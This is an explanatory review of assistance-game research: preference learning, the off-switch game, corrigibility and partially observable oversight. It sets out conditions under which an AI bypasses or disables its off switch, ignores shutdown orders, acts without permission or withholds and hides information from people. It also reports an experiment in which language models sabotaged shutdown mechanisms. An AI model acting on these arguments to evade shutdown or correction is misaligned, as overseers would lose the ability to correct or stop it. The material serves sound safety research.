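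Helping people who already know what they want is easy in this setting. If they suggest the best option more often than any other, the assistant can choose their most frequent suggestion, and the total expected loss stays bounded however long the game lasts. For a player who has to learn the payouts, the total expected loss grows at least logarithmically with time.

The same strategy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a person's usual lunch satisfies them half the time and a new dish would satisfy them 80% of the time. If the new dish disappoints them the first time, as it will one time in five, a person who always asks for whatever has worked best so far goes back to the usual lunch. An assistant that follows their most frequent request can then end up ordering it forever. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck. They also give a remedy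 for people who most often suggest whatever has worked best so far. The assistant makes the person retry every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows their most frequent suggestion. The pair then settles on the best option.

In the experiments, a simulated person had 50 rounds and four options, each of which paid either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The researchers trained assistants for five kinds of learner and measured how much reward each assistant added:

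| How the simulated person learns | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly takes the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches at random after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to the chance that each is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives little-tried options a bonus, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
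| Plays almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, an assistant that assumed they already knew their own tastes was worse than no help. The learner who repeats successes and switches after failures gained the most from an assistant with the correct model. This strategy works poorly alone because it never settles on anything. But the assistant can infer from each new suggestion exactly whether the last option worked, so it can do the learning for both of them. People who learn well by themselves are therefore not always the easiest to help. The experiments involved no real people, and it isn't clear which row of the table describes most of us. However, an assistant trained for the learner in the first row improved results for all four imperfect learners, so a rough model may be enough.

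*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds people who avoid risk to the assistive bandit setting. The robot uses information about this tendency to correct for it and raise the team's reward. This helps if the person's caution is a mistake, but it may not if caution is part of what they want. Russell's definition of preferences includes how people feel about risk.

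In a variant where the assistant moves first, Chan and colleagues' trained assistants began by having the person try every option, then watched what the person chose, and finally took over. This is sensible if tastes are fixed. But an assistant that followed this plan with Bob would have begun by offering him conspiracy theories, and an observer can't tell from people's behavior whether they have discovered that they like something or their tastes have changed.

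### No settled preference

*The Specification Trap* objected that there may be no θ to learn if some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of two options. For example, someone torn between a career in law and one in music might be offered £500 more to be a lawyer. If the two careers had been equal in value, the extra money would decide the matter. If the person is still torn, the careers were not equal and neither was better, so no pair of numbers can represent how this person values them.

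An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model cannot represent this. If the person is as likely to pick law as music both before and after the raise, the assistant must conclude either that money is worth nothing to them or that they choose at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data used to train AI systems. Raters usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. Developers could easily add that option, but in everyday life people have to take one job or the other, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour cannot reveal what people value when they had no preference to begin with.

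One reply, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty*, is to change the game so that the assistant has a list of payoffs, one for each value, instead of a single number. This assistant could act without asking when one option is at least as good as the others on every value, and otherwise leave the decision to the person.

*The Specification Trap* anticipates this and replies that it only postpones the problem. The assistant can represent many values side by side, but to act it must still weigh them, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which does not scale. This objection is stronger for some machines than for others. People choose careers rarely and probably want to make the choice themselves, so an assistant can easily ask them. A content moderation system has to balance free expression against users' safety too often to ask a human each time.

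*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions leave out incommensurable values and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It proposes aligning machines with norms suited to their social role instead. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that role norms can be incommensurable too. For example, a doctor's duties to be candid and to be kind may conflict, with no common measure for weighing them. It also predicts that developers will keep using preferences, partly because there is so much behavioural data.

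### Harsanyi's weighted sum

With several people, the assistant again needs a way to combine utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for someone else. According to Harsanyi's theorem, if everyone agrees on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum,

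w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n,

with fixed weights. This is the same form as Pettigrew's sum over selves, and like Pettigrew's it does not supply the weights.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens without the condition about agreement. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

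A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this deal. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that, to be Pareto-optimal, the robot must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and must also update the weights as it makes observations:

new weight of person i ∝ w_i × P_i(observations)

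Here P_i(observations) is the probability that person i gave in advance to what the robot has seen, allowing for the robot's own actions. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. If it rains, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.45 to 0.15. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. If it stays dry, Alice's weight falls to 0.125 and Bob's rises to 0.875.

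Alice and Bob both have reason to agree, because each expects an average weight of about 0.69 by their own forecast. Alice's is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, and Bob's is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875. When people share the same beliefs, nothing the robot sees can change the ratio of their weights, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published the result the following year in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested it with a simple agent in a simple environment.

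The arrangement is a bet that can be harsh on the loser. If Alice and Bob each repeat their own forecast every day and it rains for ten days running, the ratio of their weights reaches 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Bob then has practically no say in anything the robot does, even on matters unrelated to the weather. The theorem also assumes that each knew what the other believed and still disagreed. Critch and Russell point out that the parties must remain willing to honour the agreement once its bets are settled, which the losing side may not be. The rule seems suitable for companies that knowingly sign such a contract. It is much harder to defend for a public system that also serves children and people who never agreed to bet. Pettigrew's formula avoids such bets between selves because it uses only the present self's probabilities.

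### Exaggerating to sway the machine

Under either rule, the assistant still has to find out what everyone wants. A single person shares this task with the assistant, but when it serves a group, each member may get a better outcome by misleading it.

Suppose two housemates each demonstrate the room temperature they like, and a heating system maintains the average. Ana prefers 18 degrees and Ben prefers 22. If both are honest, the room is at 20. But if Ben behaves as if he wanted 26 and Ana stays honest, the average is 22, which is what he likes. With N people, a person's most effective demonstration is N times their own ideal minus the sum of the others' demonstrations. Ana's best response to 26 is therefore 2 × 18 − 26 = 10, and each then has reason to exaggerate further.

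In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a standard form of IRL is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation when it pools demonstrations from several people, because it matches the average of what they did. They had hoped that the best lie might be too hard to compute, as it is in some voting systems, but their program found it quickly. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard rules out a general solution. Roughly, if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences, the procedure must be a lottery between rules that let one person choose and rules that allow only two outcomes. The paper's real-life example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users, and within a day pranksters had got it to make racist remarks.

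The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the people demonstrating it. If Ben has to live at 26 degrees while he demonstrates, lying makes him uncomfortable. Let discomfort be the squared distance from his ideal temperature, and let b be how much he cares about the demonstration period compared with what follows. If Ana is honest, Ben's best demonstration is (88b + 26)/(4b + 1) degrees, which is 26 at b = 0, 22.8 at b = 1 and 22.1 at b = 10.

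Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, and b is above M, nobody has a reason to lie. Smaller values of b still reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote between three people over three options, when votes have no direct effect on the voter, a voter has some reason to vote strategically under one third of possible utility functions. When the direct effect matters as much as the result, the share falls to one ninth. The chatbot Tay might have learned less abusive language from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences. But in one simulated grid, b had to exceed 100 before honesty was the best strategy, and people who spend a long time demonstrating have to wait a long time for help.

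Honest behaviour may still reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each shows the machine their favourite, but the middle option, which neither would choose, has the highest total, 0.8. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, proves that in such cases a machine can keep losing value at a constant rate if it only watches perfectly rational people choose for a while and then commits to one option. With a single person it would lose nothing. Both versions propose that the machine carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people go on to show their second and third choices. In the worst case, the best possible total then exceeds what the machine achieves by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

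RLHF faces the same difficulty when it pools ratings from many people. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for fine-tuning language models still treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 5. B is better on average, by 1.4 units. If the raters follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they pick B 56% of the time, because those who mildly prefer A often choose B by mistake. More careful raters, with β = 5, pick A about 60% of the time, so training favours the worse answer.

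### Comparing people, and discounting spite

These totals assume that one person's 0.4 means the same as another's. Fickinger and colleagues ensure this in the earlier version by giving everyone utilities that add up to 1. Without such a rule, the machine could end up serving what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone who gets so much more out of everything than others do that favoring them produces the largest total. But equal totals are also a problem, because when a household picks a paint, a person who likes blue counts as much as a person who is allergic to one of the brands.

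It is also unclear whether a machine should give its owner's interests more weight than a stranger's. A self-driving car has to weigh its passengers' interests against those of other road users. A household robot that gave everyone on Earth equal weight might leave its owner to help people in greater need, which Russell calls the "Somalia problem". Few people would buy such a robot, but one that considered only its owner's interests would have no reason to avoid causing trouble for everyone else.

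A machine that maximises a weighted sum of people's preferences can harm someone if others wish that person ill. Suppose that three neighbours each care about their own well-being and also put a weight of −0.5 on Dan's, while Dan cares only about himself. If everyone's preferences count equally, the total weight on Dan's well-being is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the machine will make him miserable. Russell proposes ignoring any preference for others' suffering, which would raise the weight on Dan's well-being to 1.

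To apply the proposal, the machine has to know why people want things. A neighbour who opposes Dan's extension may want the daylight or may dislike Dan, and the objection is the same in both cases. Wanting an offender to go to prison is partly wanting someone to suffer, yet many people would call it justice. Pride and envy are even harder to separate out, since people value much of what they buy partly because others don't have it. Russell would give these motives no weight either, which might remove much of the reason for wanting the biggest house on the street. Once people know that the machine disregards spite, they will also have a reason to hide it, for example by claiming to be worried about the daylight.

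## When a machine lets itself be switched off

An assistant that has misread people's preferences does less damage if they can switch it off in time. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, but Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about the objective can have an incentive to allow it. His argument relies on a theorem about a very small game, and critics mostly dispute the theorem's assumptions.

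### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant with one action in mind. The action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can do one of three things:

- **Act** without giving the person a chance to intervene, for example by disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
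- **Wait**, which means announcing the action and letting the person decide. This is worth U if the person permits the action and 0 if they switch the assistant off.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person permits an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. An assistant that did not wait would act if E[U] were positive and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

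Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person permits the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The average of this larger value is at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative.

Waiting beats acting by the average harm that the person prevents, and beats switching off by the average benefit that the person lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

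Δ = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}

Both are positive if the assistant thinks the action might be good and might be bad. It then strictly prefers to wait, however confident it is that the action is good.

For example, suppose an assistant is considering an action whose utility to a person, U, is +4 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. A rational person would allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The difference of 1.2 is the expected harm that the person would prevent, 0.2 × 6.

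The result depends on the assistant treating the person's decision as evidence about U. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time regardless of U, the value of acting would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, and the assistant would do better to protect itself. An assistant that models the person as a random part of its environment will protect itself from the off switch for the same reason.

### People who press the switch by mistake

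Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

3.2(1 − ε) − 1.2ε = 3.2 − 4.4ε,

which is more than 2.0 only if ε is below 1.2/4.4, or about 27%. Above that error rate, the assistant does better by acting without permission.

People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that giving the child a prominent off switch would be irresponsible. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and a toddler pressing the switch would give it almost no information about whether it was driving badly.

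They also derive a formula for the case where the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules what the assistant would otherwise have done. The first term is what the assistant gains because people's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random. In the toddler's case, σ² is small and π is nearly flat, so the second term is larger.

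Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any pattern of errors. Five numbers then settle the choice: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting when

P(good) × P(person stops it | good) × benefit > P(bad) × P(person stops it | bad) × harm.

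The printed theorem misstates the value of waiting, but its proof has the right term. The inequality shows that the assistant has a reason to bypass the person only if they wrongly stop good actions, because waiting then loses the benefit of those actions. A person who wrongly permits bad actions is at worst no use, since the assistant would have gone ahead anyway. In the example, even if the person never permits a bad action, the assistant should bypass them once they stop more than 37.5% of good ones. *Human Control* (2023) accordingly lists four conditions that together ensure that an assistance-game agent obeys shutdown requests, one of which is that the person never makes such a request unnecessarily.

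*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that the tolerance for error can be far below 27%. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable, and 40.5 − 41ε if it is wrong with probability ε. Rob should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. An error rate that high is easy to reach, because Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

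Rob could also ask and then ignore the answer. If ε is 2% and Alice appears to say no, Rob still thinks there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Since the average gain if she likes it is 45 and the average loss if she doesn't is 5, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Neth concludes that wanting to learn what someone thinks is different from letting them decide. The difference does not appear in the theorem because a rational person's answer is always worth following.

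Neth also questions whether machines will always seek information. The off-switch theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Even a small probability of error can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

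This second criticism seems weaker than the one about misleading answers, at least for the original game. If the person is rational and their decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting for every possible value of U, so a cautious agent should be as willing to wait as any other. The criticism applies when the machine hears the person's view but still makes the decision itself, as Neth acknowledges in a footnote.

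### The price of an answer

The theorem also assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops this assumption ("corrigibility" is the usual term for a machine's willingness to accept correction). If asking reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worthwhile only when Δ is greater than c. In the first example, the assistant should ask a rational person if the interruption reduces the payoff by less than 1.2. Rob should ask Alice only if it reduces the payoff by less than 0.5, on a scale where the hotel could be worth 90.

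Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if an assistant is penalised at all for communicating and is certain of the person's utility, it never defers, even to a rational person. They recommend that people who value the off switch should not impose this penalty. But people's attention is limited, and an assistant that ignored this would interrupt them over every trivial choice.

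Part of this problem arises because the game combines two decisions, so an assistant that doesn't ask also prevents the person from stopping it. In practice, the assistant could often start work without asking and leave the switch connected. The effort of answering is a good reason not to ask about every email, but it is no reason to disable a switch that takes no effort to keep. However, leaving the switch connected is an adequate substitute for asking only if the person can notice a mistake and stop the assistant before the damage is done.

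### Deference that fades with learning

As an assistant learns what someone wants, it has less reason to defer. The table repeats the first example with different probabilities that the action is bad. The last column gives the error rate above which the assistant should stop waiting for the person.

| Probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational person | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
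|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 3.20 | 27% |
| 10% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 14% |
| 1% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.990 | 3.996 | 0.15% |

No real person is reliable enough for the last row, because an assistant that is completely certain will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows the same thing when a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot treats the orders as evidence about θ but can disobey them. The paper proves that the robot gets more reward by sometimes disobeying, unless the person is perfectly rational. In simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact the best ones. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

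This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers to a person because it expects to learn something from them. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to let them overrule it. This can happen while the machine is still unsure about θ, if it doesn't expect the person's decision to reduce that uncertainty. The theorem therefore gives people control over a machine while it is learning, but may not later, when the machine is probably also more capable.

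The incentive can disappear earlier if the machine has another way to learn U. Suppose the assistant in the first example could disable its switch and then read the person's old messages. If the messages fully revealed U, this plan would be worth 3.2, while waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 2.98, so the assistant should disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this as an important limitation, since the switch is the only source of information in their game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on a machine's sources of information as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

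Designers could strengthen a machine's incentive to wait for permission by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the assistant less valuable. The loss was greater when the assistant had many actions to choose from. An assistant with no information about its user can wait for permission, but it has no basis for choosing which action to propose.

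The usual reply to the objection is that a machine that knows what people want does not need to defer. Milli and colleagues' robot ends up disobeying only when the order is a mistake, and few people would want their car to obey a child who accidentally switched it to manual driving. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether fading deference is desirable. It is desirable if the machine is right, but even a machine that knows θ is right only if it also knows all the relevant facts that the person knows.

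### Confident and wrong

Suppose the assistant estimates a 1% chance that an action is bad, but the true chance is 50%. The values are still +4 and −6, and the person still errs 5% of the time.

| | What the assistant expects | What happens on average |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 3.90 | −1.00 |
| Waiting | 3.76 | 1.75 |

The assistant bypasses the person because it expects to gain 0.14, but it actually loses 2.75. The reply does not help here, because the assistant would reason the same way if it were right. It calculates that someone who objects is probably making a mistake, and it cannot tell from that calculation that it is the one who is mistaken.

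*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is a single wrong sign. A machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. One machine in ten has a programming error that replaces 2 − 52θ with 2 + 52θ, so it values the risky action at +54 when θ = 1. Halfway through the risky action, the person can order the machine to shut down.

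The faulty machine ignores the order. Its reward function ranks continuing above stopping for either value of θ, so it can only interpret the order as a mistake. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The payoff is then −50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

The off-switch theorem does not apply to this machine, because it assumes that the machine has the right prior and reward function. Carey argues that an off switch should not rely on this assumption, since people need the switch mainly when other safeguards have failed. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* agrees that this is a real problem but points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Under the theorem, the whole prior and reward function must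 be right for the switch to work. Carey would prefer a design that needs only one small module to be right, which engineers can verify.

The simplest such design is a rule that the machine always shuts down when told to. This raises the value of Carey's game to 0.9, because the person orders the safe action, collects 1 from each working machine and shuts down each faulty one. But the rule fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. One possible remedy is to give the machine, when it shuts down, whatever reward it would otherwise have expected. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly, for instance because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

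The programme argues that machines should be uncertain about the reward function because nobody can write down the right one. Neth also argues that if people's signals are sometimes misleading, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over reward functions, which is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth uses Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough in its prior, it would go ahead without asking.

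Milli and colleagues look for ways to detect such errors. One proposal is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and then checks how well its model predicted them. The assistant in the table above expects the person to stop it about 6% of the time, but the person would actually stop it 50% of the time, so a few dozen actions would expose the error. Their results also suggest erring toward giving the robot too many features rather than too few. Irrelevant features make it more obedient, while missing ones make it disobey when it shouldn't.

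Carey replies that a machine that checks for some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has an error of another kind. A trial period also can't help with a decision that arises only once, such as changing the colour of the sky. During the trial, the machine obeys because its designers told it to, regardless of what it calculates to be best, so the trial depends on the kind of fixed rule the off-switch theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

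### Learning from messages

In the original game, the assistant's uncertainty is assumed. Benavoli and colleagues make it the result of learning by treating the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The person's message is a set of choices, such as preferring one risotto recipe to another, which the assistant uses to estimate the person's utility function. The assistant then compares a new recipe with the person's usual one and decides whether to use the new one, keep the usual one or let the person choose.

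The conclusions match those of the original paper:

| | Assistant certain of the utility function | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always optimal |
| Fallible person | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three others, which tracked their uncertainty by methods of varying accuracy, made similar decisions to one another. The researchers conclude that engineers should not build assistants on models that give a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, such as standard neural networks.

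That is sound advice, but uncertainty is only a necessary condition. Real people and reasonable assistants belong in the bottom right-hand cell, where the theory gives no guarantees. The model also assumes that both players know the prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They suggest looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high.

The same researchers' later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extends the game to people who value several things with no fixed exchange rate between them. A manager choosing between two refund policies may give more weight to cost one day and to fairness another. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors and defer less to the manager, even though the manager has made no mistakes.

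If the assistant instead keeps a separate utility function for each value, no other option is better on all of them than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than the original result, in which the assistant had a single utility function and deferring to a rational person was the best choice. The assistant may still find acting and deferring incomparable, and it then needs a further rule to make it wait.

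### Ranking the switch above the task

Some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to make machines obey a shutdown order. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* responds by adding the shutdown instruction to the assistance game and rewarding the machine for obeying it.

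A fixed reward for complying isn't enough to ensure that a machine stops when told to. If complying is worth 10 and finishing a task is worth at most 8, the machine will stop. But if stopping means abandoning three such tasks, worth up to 24 together, it will carry on. The paper therefore ranks the two goals *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can outweigh an order to stop.

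*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar ranking with five separate parts: deference, preserving people's access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The second part addresses the weakness Carey found in the simple shutdown rule, since a machine that bypasses its switch takes away people's access to it. Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the machine sees everything.

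Current language models do not reliably obey shutdown orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* describes a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers use for instructions that should take priority. The experiment shows that stating a priority is not enough to make a model follow it, but it does not test the off-switch theorem, because nobody had trained these models to solve an assistance game.

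A strict ranking gives up the flexibility that the off-switch game was designed to capture. A car that put every shutdown order first would have to obey the toddler. Its designers would need to specify whose orders count and make sure that stopping is safe, as it is when a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* leaves open how to build such a ranking into a real system. Its model also has no time dimension, so it does not rule out a machine that accepts a small loss today to influence whether anyone will press the button tomorrow.

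## When the machine knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't. Real assistants often know things the person doesn't, because they have read the whole codebase or have sensors where the person has none. Under partial observability, where each side sees only part of the situation, an assistant with the right objective may do better by acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational.

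### The file-deletion game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, give the example of a person who wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only they know which. The assistant obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, wait for permission or give up, but the two cannot exchange any other information. Running the code is worth:

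| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code does little harm on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. Over the four equally likely combinations, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

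Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The assistant gains by not asking about legacy code because the person would stop that code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it doesn't.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person knows, the assistant always waits in some optimal pair of policies. The original game is one such case, but the result requires only that the person know at least as much as the assistant. If instead the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, the assistant never waits in some optimal pair. This second condition holds for a machine that has finished learning what someone wants and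 can see everything they see.

An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always wait. In the file-deletion game, it would only need to report "legacy" or "modern", and the payoff would rise to 2. The example is therefore most relevant when what the assistant knows is too long or technical to pass on.

### Remedies that backfire

Given these extremes, one might expect an assistant to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can defer less. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

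| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, they refuse on 1.0 and 1.1 and agree on 2.0. The assistant then does best by waiting every time, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number, they should refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. Those choices are right for code B but backwards for code A, so the assistant now runs code A without asking. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still had to wait every time.

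Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less often. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant waits for permission when a program has few or some bugs, and acts alone when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

Limited communication can have the same effect. In the paper's example, the assistant sees one of three situations, two rare and one common. If it can say nothing, it waits in all three. If it has two possible messages, it uses them to tell the person which rare situation has arisen, and acts alone in the common one. With three messages it can report everything and goes back to always waiting. If the common situation arises 98% of the time, adding the second message cuts how often the assistant waits from 100% to 2%. (With the printed payoffs, a policy of always waiting does equally well, but raising one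 of them by half breaks the tie.)

In all these games, more information or more messages never lower the best payoff the person and the assistant can achieve together. The assistant's independence therefore does no harm as measured by that payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids the switch to maximise it is a worry. They also leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

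### A warning that nobody would heed

An assistant may also keep quiet because it expects the person to ignore it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and that the stack will probably fall. The operator cannot see this. To them, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and they put the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. Their estimate is therefore

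0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

so they would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking costs 100. Since it would change nothing, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

The robot and the operator could avoid this by agreeing that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then know to respond to a request by stopping the robot. The robot is only 50% sure that this operator minds such accidents, but the agreement still raises the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

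Without an agreement, the operator can learn from accidents. One toppled stack is enough here to show that a shelf is unsound, because stacks never topple on a sound one. The robot can instead ask even though the operator will ignore it the first time, so that they take the next request seriously. This works only if the operator understands what a request means. Tong has not worked out how best to combine the two approaches, and the model leaves out lasting changes to the warehouse.

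### Hiding information to help

The assistants discussed so far only withhold what they know. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever interfere with what the person can see. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left the person better informed. They find three reasons an ideal assistant might interfere.

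One reason for an assistant to hide information from a person is to communicate something it cannot tell them directly. For example, a person may be choosing from a list which version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If two of the five listed versions would work, a person choosing at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and 100% of the time with the shortened one.

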